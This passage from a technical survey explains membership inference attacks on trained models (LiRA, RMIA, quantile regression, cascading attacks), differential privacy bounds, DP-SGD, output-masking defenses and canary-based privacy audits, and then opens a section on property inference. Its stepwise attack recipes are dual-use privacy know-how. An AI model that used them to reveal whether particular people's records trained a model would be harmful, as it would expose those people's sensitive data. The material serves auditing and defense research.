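The full version of LiRA, which Carlini and colleagues call the online attack, works as follows:

1. Collect a pool of records that includes the candidates, and train N shadow models on random halves of it. Choose the halves so that each candidate is in the training data of exactly half of the models.
2. For each candidate, query all the shadow models and convert their confidences to logits. Compute the mean and standard deviation separately for models that trained on the candidate ("in") and models that didn't ("out").
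3. Query the target model on the candidate and convert its confidence to a logit.
4. Divide the height of the "in" bell curve at this logit by the height of the "out" bell curve. Answer "member" if the result exceeds the threshold.

The attacker uses the same shadow models for every candidate in the pool, so testing 50,000 images takes no more training than testing one. But testing a candidate added later requires a lot of additional training, because the attacker has no models trained on it.

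The offline attack avoids this problem by using only "out" models, which the attacker can train in advance. It measures how unusual the target's logit would be for a non-member. In the example, about 1% of models trained without the hard record would give it a logit of 5.293 or more, compared with 46% of models trained without the easy one.

Both versions work better with several queries. Image classifiers are usually trained on each image and on mirrored and slightly shifted copies of it, so the attacker can query those copies too. On CIFAR-10, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the extra queries raised the online attack's true-positive rate from 5.6% with one query to 7.5% with two and 8.4% with 18. Using all 162 possible copies brought no further gain.

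Carlini and colleagues report that the offline attack is nearly as strong as the online one, with a true-positive rate of 7.1% in the same test. But in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (2023), Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri ran the original code and found the offline attack much weaker than published. Jebreel and Sánchez likewise measured 3.3% for the offline attack and 10.3% for the online attack on CIFAR-10. The "in" models therefore seem to matter more than the original results suggest.

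### Why a few confident answers matter more than accuracy

Researchers had mostly judged attacks by balanced accuracy, the share of correct answers on equal numbers of members and non-members. Carlini and colleagues criticize this measure by comparing two hypothetical attacks. The first is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random about everyone else. The second is right 50.05% of the time about any user. Both have a balanced accuracy of 50.05%. But in a dataset of a million people, the first attack reliably reveals the membership of about 1,000 of them, while the second is barely better than guessing for everyone.

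They found the same problem in a real attack, the loss threshold of Yeom and colleagues. It had a balanced accuracy of 60% against a CIFAR-10 model with 92% test accuracy, but its strongest predictions of membership, the 1% of images with the lowest loss, were right only 48% of the time. The 1% with the highest loss were all non-members, as the attack predicted. The attack is good at recognizing non-members because a model seldom has a high loss on an image it trained on. It can't confidently recognize members because the model also has a very low loss on easy images it has never seen.

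Balanced accuracy also weights both kinds of error equally, but for many attackers one kind is worse than the other. Someone trying to extract training data might generate a huge number of candidates and use membership inference to pick out the real ones. Missing some members matters little to them, but even a small false-positive rate would leave the real records outnumbered by false ones. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%.

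The table compares several attacks under this measure, with 256 shadow models for those that need them. Random guessing would score 0.1% and 50%. The attack by Long and colleagues targets only outliers, images unlike any others, and makes no confident guess about the rest.

| Attack | TPR at 0.1% FPR, CIFAR-10 | TPR at 0.1% FPR, CIFAR-100 | Balanced accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Balanced accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
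|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 0.0% | 0.0% | 59.4% | 78.0% |
| Shokri and colleagues | 0.3% | 1.6% | 59.6% | 74.5% |
| Sablayrolles and colleagues | 1.7% | 7.4% | 56.3% | 69.1% |
| Long and colleagues | 2.2% | 4.7% | 53.5% | 54.5% |
| LiRA | 8.4% | 27.6% | 63.8% | 82.6% |

On CIFAR-10, LiRA's balanced accuracy is only about four points higher than that of the original shadow model attack, but it identifies 28 times as many members at the low false-positive rate. It still misses more than nine in ten members at that rate. The outlier attack has the lowest accuracy in the table but identifies the second most CIFAR-10 members at the low false-positive rate. LiRA's lead is much smaller on a small language model, where it identifies 1.4% of members and the next best attack identifies 1.1%.

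### What per-record calibration adds

Sablayrolles and colleagues had already given each record its own threshold in 2019, and Carlini and colleagues call that work the most direct influence on LiRA. The earlier attack trains shadow models with and without a record, averages the loss in each case and sets the threshold halfway between the two averages. It doesn't measure how much the losses vary, so in the example of the hard record it would give the same answer whether the standard deviation was 1 or 3.

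To find out which parts of LiRA mattered, Carlini and colleagues started from the loss threshold and added them one at a time. On CIFAR-10, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the true-positive rate changed as follows:

| Attack | TPR |
|---|---|
| One loss threshold for all records | 0.0% |
| Separate threshold for each record | 1.7% |
| Logits instead of losses | 1.9% |
| Gaussian likelihood ratio | 5.6% |
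| Several queries per record | 8.4% |

The rate was 0.1%, no better than guessing, when the attack used logits and several queries but a single threshold for all records. The other improvements are therefore worthwhile only with per-record calibration.

The test also measures how exposed each record is, by dividing the distance between the "in" and "out" means by the sum of the two standard deviations. The result is 1.5 for the hard record in the example and 0.15 for the easy one. Carlini and colleagues added 1,000 unusual images to CIFAR-10's training data to see how they would score. Ordinary CIFAR-10 images scored close to zero. ImageNet images from the same ten classes scored somewhat higher, and deliberately mislabeled images scored much higher.

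### Problems with the measurement

A true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate is an average over records, so it can hide a person whose record the attack almost always detects. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Aerni and colleagues with a false-positive rate of 0.1% for each record. The attack's true-positive rate averaged 4% but reached 99.9% for a single record.

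Jälkö and colleagues also show that the usual experimental design exaggerates leakage. Researchers typically draw every training set from one fixed pool, often taking half of it each time. Two such sets share about half of their records, so the models vary less than models trained on independent samples. For N records drawn from a pool of N₊, the variance is multiplied by about 1 − N/N₊, or one half here. If a record's "in" and "out" means are one standard deviation apart under independent sampling, the true AUC is 0.76, but halving the variance raises the measured AUC to 0.84.

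Dividing the measured variance by the same factor corrects for this but can overcorrect, because the variation that comes from random seeds doesn't shrink. This correction worked well on medical images but underestimated leakage on census data when each training set was a large share of the pool. Estimating the two kinds of variation separately generally came closer on the census data but requires training more models.

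Another problem arises when researchers combine the scores of many records and apply one threshold to them all. An overall false-positive rate of 0.1% might then be 1% for some records and zero for others. In experiments by Jälkö and colleagues, this overestimated the average true-positive rate. They fix it by rescaling each record's logits so that those from its "out" models have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which offline LiRA already does. LiRA's original results came from random halves of a fixed pool, so they may be somewhat too high as estimates for fresh data.

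### Getting by with fewer shadow models

LiRA needs many shadow models because it estimates two means and two standard deviations for every record. Carlini and colleagues found little benefit beyond 64 models, but performance fell quickly below that. With fewer than 64, it works better to estimate only the means for each record and use the same standard deviations for all of them.

Zarifzadeh and colleagues designed the robust membership inference attack (RMIA), which works with far fewer shadow models. It divides the target model's confidence in the candidate record's true label by the shadow models' average confidence in that label. This ratio measures how much better the target fits the record than a typical model does. The attack then compares the candidate's ratio with the same ratio for many other records from the population. The score is the share of these comparisons in which the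 candidate's ratio is at least γ times the other record's, where γ is at least 1.

Suppose the target model's confidence on a record is 0.90 and the shadow models average 0.60, so the ratio is 1.5. If γ is 1 and 990 of 1,000 other records have lower ratios, the score is 0.99. About 1% of non-members would score that high, so an attacker who wants a false-positive rate of 1% can use 0.99 as the threshold.

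The table gives their results on CIFAR-10, with true-positive rates at a false-positive rate of 0.01%.

| Shadow models | LiRA, AUC | RMIA, AUC | LiRA, TPR | RMIA, TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (both offline) | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| 4 (LiRA online, RMIA offline) | 0.67 | 0.71 | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| 254 (both online) | 0.72 | 0.72 | 3.4% | 4.3% |

RMIA leads by a large margin with a single shadow model but only a small one with 254. Zarifzadeh and colleagues also tested offline attacks on non-members from a different image collection. LiRA did little better than guessing on these, while RMIA's AUC was at least 21% higher than that of the next-best shadow-model attack. Performance on such non-members matters for extraction, where most candidates look unlike the training data.

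*Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* proves that RMIA with γ = 1 is equivalent to BASE, a simpler attack that it describes as much more efficient. The BASE score is the logarithm of the candidate's ratio and involves no comparison with other records. Comparing that ratio with those of other records helps the attacker choose a threshold, but can't change which of two candidates looks more like a member. *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, which introduced RMIA, attributes the attack's strength to this comparison, but when γ is 1, RMIA's advantage with few shadow models must come mainly from having only one average to estimate for each record.

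Brännvall (2026), in *Exponential-Family Membership Inference*, similarly shows that BASE, RMIA and LiRA all estimate the same likelihood ratio under different assumptions. They range in complexity from BASE, which estimates one number per record, to LiRA, which estimates four. He tested attacks across this range on twelve combinations of dataset and network. At low false-positive rates, the simpler attacks generally did better with eight shadow models and the more complex ones with 254, with the order reversing at around 32 to 64.

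This conflicts with Zarifzadeh and colleagues' claim that RMIA is better with any number of shadow models. Brännvall kept γ at 1, which may explain part of the difference. His rule of matching the attack's complexity to the number of shadow models is still the safer guide, since it held across all twelve combinations. An auditor can also run both attacks. *PrivacyGuard* (2025), a toolkit for testing models, includes them.

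Brännvall also improved LiRA's estimates of the standard deviation. With eight shadow models, each estimate uses only about four values. When there are fewer than 64 models, the published LiRA code therefore uses shared estimates for all records, then switches abruptly to separate estimates for each record. His variant, BaVarIA, blends the two and gives more weight to the record's own values as the number of models grows. It matched or slightly outperformed online LiRA on average. In the offline setting, it did better on ten of the twelve combinations.

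Another approach is to make each shadow model more like the target. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) describes a method by Galichin and colleagues that trains shadow models to imitate the target's outputs. The method outperformed LiRA on image classifiers, although training the shadow models still required the most computation.

### Predicting the threshold directly

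Quantile regression, which did better than LiRA on unseen classes, gives each record its own threshold without shadow models. In *Scalable Membership Inference Attacks via Quantile Regression*, Bertran and colleagues train one model to predict the score that only a small share α of similar non-members would exceed.

The model learns this by minimizing the pinball loss, which penalizes errors in one direction more than the other. If α is 1%, predicting a score one point too low adds 0.99 to the loss, and predicting it one point too high adds 0.01. The best prediction is therefore the value that 99% of scores fall below. Bertran and colleagues prove that, if training finds the minimum, the resulting attack has a false-positive rate of α on average over the population.

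Bertran and colleagues compared their attack with LiRA, which used up to eight shadow models. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, their attack had a precision of 99.6% on ImageNet, and LiRA had 98.7%. With equal numbers of members and non-members, these figures imply true-positive rates of about 28% and 8%. On CIFAR-10, their attack's precision was only 64%, compared with 94% for LiRA. They suggest that 25,000 CIFAR images were too few to learn good thresholds. In all their experiments, the attack whose thresholds had the lowest pinball loss also performed best, so the weak result on CIFAR-10 seems to come from the training of the thresholds rather than from the idea behind the attack.

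The ImageNet result depends heavily on the target model. When Zarifzadeh and colleagues ran quantile regression against their own ImageNet models, it identified only 0.06% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.01%. With four shadow models each, LiRA identified 0.01% and RMIA 0.45%. Zarifzadeh and colleagues also note that tuning quantile regression takes a lot of computation. On ImageNet, Bertran and colleagues needed 16 hours on a graphics processor for the final model, and 128 hours including the tuning.

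### Learning from other records

LiRA tests each record separately, even when the attacker wants to know about thousands. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cascading and Proxy Membership Inference Attacks* that this wastes information. Suppose the target model has high confidence on two nearly identical photographs. Training on either one could explain its confidence on both. If the attacker becomes sure that one is a member, the model's confidence on the other becomes weaker evidence that it is a member too.

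Their cascading attack uses such connections in rounds. It runs an ordinary attack such as LiRA, picks out the records that are almost certainly members, and trains new shadow models that all include those records. It then tests the remaining records against the new models, and repeats the process until no remaining record meets that standard. On handwritten digits, this raised LiRA's true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.001% more than fivefold. Each round requires training another set of shadow models.

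Du and colleagues also have a method for attackers who can't train any models on the candidate. The attacker takes similar records that the shadow models did train on and uses the models' outputs on them to estimate how a model would behave on the candidate after training on it. This estimate fills the main gap in offline LiRA, and they report that the method substantially outperformed all earlier attacks in that setting.

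### When the attacker's data or training recipe is wrong

In most LiRA experiments, the shadow models and the target are trained on data from the same pool, so their training sets partly overlap. A real attacker would rarely have any of the target's training data. Carlini and colleagues tested whether this overlap matters using CINIC-10, which is large enough to divide into separate parts, and found the attack just as successful without overlap. The attack was weaker at low false-positive rates when the target was trained on CIFAR-10 images and the shadow models on ImageNet images of the same classes, although its AUC rose, which they could not explain.

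Zarifzadeh and colleagues made a similar change, training the target model on CIFAR-10 and the shadow models on CINIC-10. This affected all the attacks, but RMIA still had the highest AUC (up to 25% higher than LiRA's with two shadow models) and identified more members at low false-positive rates.

Carlini and colleagues also tested the attack with shadow models trained differently from the target model. Using the wrong optimizer hardly weakened the attack, and neither did using a slightly larger or smaller network of the same type. The attack weakened most when the attacker guessed wrong about how the owner mirrored, shifted or partly masked the training images. The attacker uses that guess both to train the shadow models and to choose which altered copies of an image to query.

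They also attacked CIFAR-10 models that someone else had trained and published. When the shadow models differed in size from the target, the true-positive rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate dropped only from 5% to 4%. But the attacker used the owner's training code, so the test shows only that the attack still works when the shadow models are the wrong size.

Setting the threshold is harder. LiRA's original evaluation chose it using the target model's own members and non-members, which a real attacker can't do. Jebreel and Sánchez set thresholds from shadow models instead. On CIFAR-10 models with strong measures against overfitting, these thresholds missed a goal of a 0.1% false-positive rate and did worse with a goal of 0.001%. For the lower goal, the actual rate averaged 0.033%, or 33 times the goal, compared with 0.002% when they used the same standard deviations for all records. An attacker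 who needs very few false positives may therefore do better with the cruder, shared standard deviations, even with 256 shadow models.

How the owner trains the model affects the attack more than any of these mistakes by the attacker. Jebreel and Sánchez measured a true-positive rate of 10.3% at a false-positive rate of 0.1% against CIFAR-10 models trained as in the original LiRA experiments. Stronger measures against overfitting reduced the true-positive rate to 2.7%. Starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet reduced it to 0.5%, while test accuracy rose from 93.6% to 97.0%. They conclude that the models most vulnerable to LiRA are the least suitable for sensitive fields such as medicine.

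Carlini and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, that more accurate CIFAR-10 models were easier to attack. Both results can hold if a model's vulnerability depends on how it becomes accurate. Larger networks were more vulnerable in Carlini and colleagues' experiments, whereas Jebreel and Sánchez improved accuracy with a pretrained network that relies less on the new training images. A model owner with little data or very uneven classes may be less able to reduce overfitting. Even the rate of 0.5% is five times what guessing would achieve, and because it is an average, a few records could be much more exposed.

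## What differential privacy limits, and what defenses achieve

Differential privacy limits every membership inference attack, including those not yet invented. The limit applies to the trained model itself, so it holds whether an attacker has the parameters or can only send queries. Reducing overfitting weakens LiRA but doesn't guarantee protection against future attacks.

### A limit on every membership test

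Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies*, state the definition for a training algorithm. T is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set R of possible models,

P(T(D) is in R) ≤ e^ε × P(T(D′) is in R) + δ

A smaller ε forces the two probabilities closer together and makes the guarantee stronger. The δ allows a small chance of failure. An algorithm that publishes one randomly chosen record out of n satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, so researchers usually keep δ below 1/n.

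To apply this to a membership attack, let D contain a certain patient's file and let D′ contain some other file in its place. Let R be all the models that would make the attacker answer "member". The probability on the left is then the attack's true-positive rate, and the one on the right is its false-positive rate:

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

These rates describe repeated training with and without one particular file, so the limit applies to the most exposed patient as much as to anyone else. It holds even if the attacker already knows every other record in the dataset.

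When δ is 0, the definition also implies, by Bayes' rule, that seeing the model can't multiply an attacker's odds of membership by more than e^ε. At ε = 1, an attacker who starts with a probability of 50% can't get above about 73%, and one who starts with 1% can't get above about 2.7%.

The limit on the membership advantage, again with δ = 0, takes four steps:

1. The definition gives TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR.
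2. Swapping the two datasets and looking at the answer "non-member" gives 1 − FPR ≤ e^ε × (1 − TPR).
3. Adding these together gives 1 + advantage ≤ e^ε × (1 − advantage), since the advantage is TPR − FPR.
4. Therefore, advantage ≤ (e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1).

Humphries and colleagues prove that this also holds in the membership game, and that a positive δ adds 2δ to the numerator. Yeom and colleagues had proved a looser limit of e^ε − 1, using only one of the two inequalities and replacing the remaining rate with its maximum of 1. At ε = 1, the newer limit is 0.46, while the older one is 1.72, which is uninformative because advantage cannot exceed 1.

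The newer limit is the lowest that can hold in general. Suppose an algorithm reports whether a patient is in the data, but is correct only 73% of the time. It satisfies the definition with ε = 1, since 73% is e times 27%. An attacker who relies on the report has an advantage of 0.46, which is the newer limit for ε = 1.

| ε | Highest possible TPR at 0.1% FPR | Highest possible advantage | Older limit on advantage |
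|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.46 | 1.72 |
| 2 | 0.74% | 0.76 | 6.39 |
| 5 | 14.8% | 0.987 | 147 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.999 | 2,980 |

At ε = 5 the limit on the advantage is almost useless, but the limit on the true-positive rate still means that an attacker who wrongly flags at most one non-member in a thousand misses at least 85% of members. At ε = 8 neither limit helps. Both are upper bounds, and real attacks often fall far below them.

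*Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* (Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues, 2026) explains that the guarantee still holds after any further processing of the model, so the owner can publish the model. Using the same data repeatedly weakens the guarantee. Two models trained on the same records with ε = 1 each have a combined ε of up to 2. If a person contributed ten records, the simplest calculation multiplies ε by ten. Differential privacy doesn't hide facts about the dataset as a whole, and it doesn't cover what a user types into the finished model.

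### Clipping and noise

The most popular way to train a neural network with this guarantee is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). In ordinary training, each record in a batch contributes a gradient, which determines how far to shift each parameter and in which direction. An unusual record can have a very large gradient and leave a clear mark on the model. DP-SGD prevents this by changing each training step:

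1. Draw a batch at random, giving every record the same small chance of inclusion.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each record in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient. If its length exceeds a limit C, scale it down to C. With C = 1, for example, the gradient (3, 4) has a length of 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8).
4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add random Gaussian noise to every coordinate, with a standard deviation proportional to C.
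5. Divide by the batch size and update the parameters as usual.

Privacy accounting then combines the privacy losses of all the steps into one ε. Random batches lower this total because any given record is left out of most steps. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Rao, Hawkins and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for this reduction. If a step has privacy loss ε on a random share q of the data, its privacy loss for the whole dataset is only ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)), or about 0.017 when ε = 1 and q = 1%.

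Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, trained Google's language model of the same name for 100,000 steps on batches of about 518,000 text sequences. One sequence could change the sum of the gradients by at most C, and the noise in each coordinate had a standard deviation of about 0.61 times C. Noise of this size can hide the effect of one sequence, but not a pattern that thousands of sequences share.

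In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) tested whether clipping would be enough without the noise. They planted made-up training examples, called canaries, that contained email addresses and phone numbers, and repeated each one up to 50 times. They then gave the trained model the text before the address or number and checked whether it produced the rest. Without any protection, a one-billion-parameter Llama model reproduced 95% of the canaries repeated 20 times. Clipping reduced this to 39%, but the clipped model still reproduced every canary repeated 50 times. On one of the four models, clipping increased extraction at 50 repetitions from 62% to 83%.

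With noise added for an ε of 5, extraction attacks recovered no canaries from the four models in 9,600 attempts. This is stronger protection than differential privacy guarantees at that ε. The guarantee covers one training example, so for a phone number that appears in 50 examples, the simplest calculation gives an ε of 250, which rules out practically nothing. The experiment shows only that these attacks failed, and a stronger one might succeed.

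### The cost in accuracy

Clipping and noise also remove information the model could have used. In the experiment by Noor and colleagues, the Llama model's accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 79% to 47%, where guessing would give about 33%. A larger Gemma model's accuracy fell less, from 87% to 74%.

VaultGemma, which has an ε of at most 2, correctly answered 51.8% of questions on an elementary science test. Gemma 3, a model of the same size trained without differential privacy, answered 71.3%, although it also had a newer training recipe. Sinha and colleagues compare VaultGemma's abilities to those of ordinary models from about five years earlier. They found no memorized text when they prompted VaultGemma with excerpts from about a million training samples, whereas every other Gemma model they tested had memorized some.

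VaultGemma's guarantee covers a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a person or even a document. The training data could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee applies to each copy separately. By the simplest calculation, such a document's ε could be as high as 14.

Image classifiers trained from scratch with differential privacy also lose a lot of accuracy. On ImageNet, *DP-MicroAdam* (2025) lists 32.4% for DP-SGD at ε = 8 and 39.2% for the best published result, while similar networks trained without privacy reach well over 70%. Rao and colleagues report 83% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, but their method treats the labels as public and protects only the images.

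Starting from a network pretrained on public images recovers much of the performance lost to differential privacy. Mokhtari and colleagues fine-tuned such a network to classify eye disease from retinal scans. Its AUC (a measure of how well it ranks scans by disease) was 69.3% at ε = 1, 80.8% at ε = 8 and 83.6% without privacy. The best models trained from scratch scored 63.7%, 67.4% and 69.7% at the same settings. On CIFAR-10, a pretrained network reached 94.7% accuracy at ε = 1. The medical results are probably a better guide for hospitals, because ordinary photographs resemble CIFAR-10 images much more than they resemble retinal scans. The privacy guarantee doesn't protect anyone whose data was in the public images.

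If Feldman is right that the most accurate models have to memorize some rare records, better algorithms can't remove the whole cost.

### Correlated records

The advantage limit in the membership game assumes that members and non-members are independent draws from one population. Humphries and colleagues consider a different game, in which the owner trains on patients from one of a city's several hospitals and the non-members are patients of the others. The attacker knows what each hospital's patients are like but not which hospital supplied the data, so a patient's record alone doesn't reveal membership.

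The limit fails in this game. In an extreme case, all of a hospital's records might be identical, and anyone who could tell from the model which hospital supplied the data would then know whether each patient in the city was a member. Differential privacy makes a change in one record hard to detect, but switching hospitals changes all n records, and applying the definition n times allows a ratio of up to e^(nε).

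To test how severe this could be, Humphries and colleagues sorted US census records into two clusters with different characteristics, trained on one and used the other as non-members. Existing attacks achieved a near-perfect advantage at ε of 1 or more. They also found weaker effects without dividing the data artificially. Attacks became more successful when the members came from one of four heart clinics, or when two research groups had prepared the members' and non-members' records from the same census. DP-SGD made little difference in this last case.

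Humphries and colleagues stress that this is not a flaw in differential privacy. As in Mary's case, withholding one record wouldn't have prevented the inference, because the model reveals which group it learned from. But for a patient whose membership reveals a diagnosis, a correct guess does the same harm however the attacker made it. A hospital should therefore not treat a small ε as a guarantee that nobody can guess who its patients are.

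### Changing the outputs

An owner who can't accept the loss of accuracy may try a defense without a guarantee. Shokri and colleagues tested several on neural networks for their 100-class shopping and hospital tasks. The simplest return less of the prediction vector without changing the model. The others raise the softmax temperature, which makes the confidences more even, or use L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameters during training.

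| Defense | Purchases, test accuracy | Purchases, attack accuracy | Hospital, test accuracy | Hospital, attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Three highest confidences only | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Confidences rounded to one decimal | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| Temperature of 20 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| Label only | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
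| Moderate regularization | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Strong regularization | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.52 |

Rounding and shortening the prediction vector barely weakened the attack. Returning only the label weakened it more on the shopping data, but the generalization gap still shows in the labels, so the attack did about as well as one that checks only whether the prediction is correct.

The temperature defense divides the raw scores by 20 before the softmax. It would turn the earlier hospital output of (0.844, 0.114, 0.042) into (0.362, 0.327, 0.311). The new output looks much less confident, but an attacker who knows the temperature can undo the change. The logarithm of 0.362/0.327 is about 0.1, and multiplying by 20 gives about 2, the original difference between the first two raw scores.

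Moderate regularization gave the best tradeoff, because it made both models more accurate on new data while weakening the attack. Strong regularization reduced the attack to little better than guessing, but it lowered accuracy by 3 percentage points on the shopping data and 20 on the hospital data. These attack figures are averages from 2016, so they don't show that the regularized models would protect an unusual patient from LiRA.

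MemGuard, a later defense, adds noise to the model's confidences to fool an attack model without changing the predicted label. This approach, called confidence masking, fails against an attacker who ignores the confidences. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* showed that such an attacker can make small changes to the input and check whether the predicted label changes. A model trained on a photograph tends to classify altered copies of it correctly too, so members usually keep their label through more changes.

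Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, used this weakness against HAMP, a defense that replaces the confidences with random values in the same order. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, ordinary LiRA caught only 2.1% of members. They then queried the model on 18 altered copies of each image and recorded only whether it classified each one correctly. A simple classifier, trained on the same kind of results from shadow models, caught almost three times as many members as LiRA.

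### Testing defenses on the most exposed records

Aerni and colleagues argue that averages make such defenses look better than they are by hiding the most exposed records. Measuring the attack on the single most exposed record took them 20,000 models. They got nearly the same result with 64 models by planting 500 canaries, deliberately mislabeled images that imitate that record, and scoring the attack only on those. Using the 500 most exposed natural images instead would have given a true-positive rate of 63%, compared with 99.9% for the most exposed image, because few images are that exposed.

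They applied this test to five defenses on CIFAR-10, including HAMP, choosing canaries to suit each one. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, the true-positive rate on the canaries was between 2 and more than 50 times as high as on ordinary images. The ranking of the defenses also changed. One defense trains its final model only on synthetic images, which a model trained on the private data helps to produce. It looked like one of the safest on average, but the attack identified 72% of its canaries.

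Another defense, SELENA, trains several teacher models on overlapping parts of the data. A final model then learns from the teachers' predictions, using for each image only teachers that never trained on it. This provably reveals nothing about an image if the attacker queries only that image, but the proof does not account for similar images. Suppose the data contains a mislabeled photograph and a near-duplicate with the right label. Teachers that trained on the mislabeled photograph but not on the duplicate may give the duplicate the wrong label, which the final model then learns. The attack caught 53% of mislabeled canaries that could have a duplicate in the data, against 14% of those without one. Each duplicate was present only half the time, so this leak could expose at most about 50% of the canaries.

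Aerni and colleagues also compared the defenses with DP-SGD using so little noise that its guarantee was meaningless. Its ε was above 3,000 in a version with at least 88% accuracy, and above 100 million in one with 91%. Even so, every other defense leaked far more on its canaries at similar accuracy, at least 5.5 times as much as the 91% version. Attacks can still fail when ε is huge, because the guarantee has to hold against an attacker who sees every noisy training step, while the attacker in these experiments saw only the finished model.

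This makes weak DP-SGD a sensible first choice for an owner who needs high accuracy, though the evidence comes from one image dataset and the attacks known in 2024. But when Aerni and colleagues raised the model's accuracy to around 92%, weak DP-SGD no longer gave the most exposed images reasonable protection.

### Auditing a guarantee

An attack can also check a claimed guarantee. Rearranging the limit on the true-positive rate gives

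ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

Suppose an auditor trains many models with a canary and many without it, and an attack detects the canary with a true-positive rate of 50% and a false-positive rate of 1%. If δ is negligible, ε must be at least ln(50), or about 3.9. An owner who claimed an ε of 2 has made a mistake in the proof or the code. A low bound from an audit doesn't show that ε is low, because a better attack or a different canary might have raised the bound.

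Showing that ε is high requires training many models, because the attack's error rates have to be estimated from a sample. If the attack gives no false alarms on 1,000 models trained without the canary, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. Even a perfect attack would then show only that ε is at least about 5.8.

In 2023, Steinke and colleagues proposed an auditing method that needs only one training run. The auditor prepares many canaries, flips a coin for each to decide whether to include it, and trains the model once. An attack then guesses which canaries were included. If δ is 0, each guess is right with probability at most e^ε / (e^ε + 1), which is 73% at ε = 1. If 900 of 1,000 guesses are right, ε must be at least about ln(9), or 2.2, minus an allowance for luck. The attack may also skip canaries it is unsure about. Using a single run gives looser estimates,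 and Aerni and colleagues trained 64 models instead to get tighter ones.

Better canaries can raise the lower bound on ε that an audit produces. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) optimized canary images for single-run audits of DP-SGD classifiers. At the higher values of ε it tested, up to 8, these canaries gave higher lower bounds than random or mislabeled images. At ε = 1 the improvement was less consistent, probably because the training noise hid most of the signal.

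The choice of canary matters for language models too. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on emails from the energy company Enron. They added 3,000 canaries to the training data and held out another 3,000 for comparison. The canaries were emails that a language model wrote at a high sampling temperature, which makes unlikely words more common. The attack scored each canary by how much fine-tuning had raised its probability.

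These strange but partly readable emails were easier to detect than real emails, form letters filled with random personal details, or strings of random tokens. A model may need many repetitions to learn a completely random string. In some cases in further experiments with differentially private training, only the new canaries showed significant leakage, so an audit using just the older kinds would have missed it.

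The choice of attack matters as much as the choice of canary. Rossi, Aerni and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models*, point out that applying LiRA to a text's total loss treats its tokens as independent, although each token depends on the ones before it. They adapted LiRA to model how the losses of different tokens vary together. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the adapted attack found up to 87.5 times as many planted texts, with little extra computation. They were measuring memorization rather than testing a claimed ε, but a weak attack would also cause a privacy audit to underestimate leakage.

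Mitchell and colleagues also audited the common practice of releasing only synthetic text written by a model, instead of the model itself. They generated 100,000 synthetic emails, fine-tuned a second model on them and looked for the original canaries in that model. The canaries were much harder to detect than with access to the original model, but the second model could still complete some of them.

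## What a model reveals about its training set as a whole

Property inference means working out a fact about the whole training set from the trained model. For example, an attacker might work out what share of the faces used to train a smile detector were women's, even if the owner never published that figure. The attacker doesn't need any particular record, and the answer doesn't reveal whether any particular person was in the training set.

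A fact inferred from a model can concern either its training dataset or the distribution behind it. Suppose half of a website's users are women, and the owner trains a model on photographs of 1,000 random users, of whom 520 are women. The share of women is 52% in the dataset and 50% in the population. Across random samples of this size, the share has a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points. With 36,000 photographs, this falls to about 0.3 points, and the two shares nearly match. Suri and Evans (2021), in *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks*, define the attack as inferring facts about the distribution, and call it distribution inference. For example, a competitor may want to know who a company's customers are, but has little interest in which of them were sampled.

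### Classifiers that classify classifiers

Ateniese, Felici and colleagues (2013), in *Hacking Smart Machines with Smarter Ones*, introduced the attack three years before Shokri and colleagues attacked membership. They were thinking of trade secrets. If two firms sell speech recognizers that use the same well-known algorithm, and one works better, the difference probably lies in its training data. The other firm might then want to know what kinds of speakers its rival recorded. Their attacker has the classifier's parameters, as a customer who buys the software might, and proceeds as follows:

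1. Assemble many datasets, some with the property and some without it.
2. Train a shadow model on each.
3. Convert each model's parameters into lists of numbers, and label them "with" or "without".
4. Train a meta-classifier, which takes descriptions of other classifiers as its input, to tell the two kinds apart.
5. Apply it to the target model's parameters.

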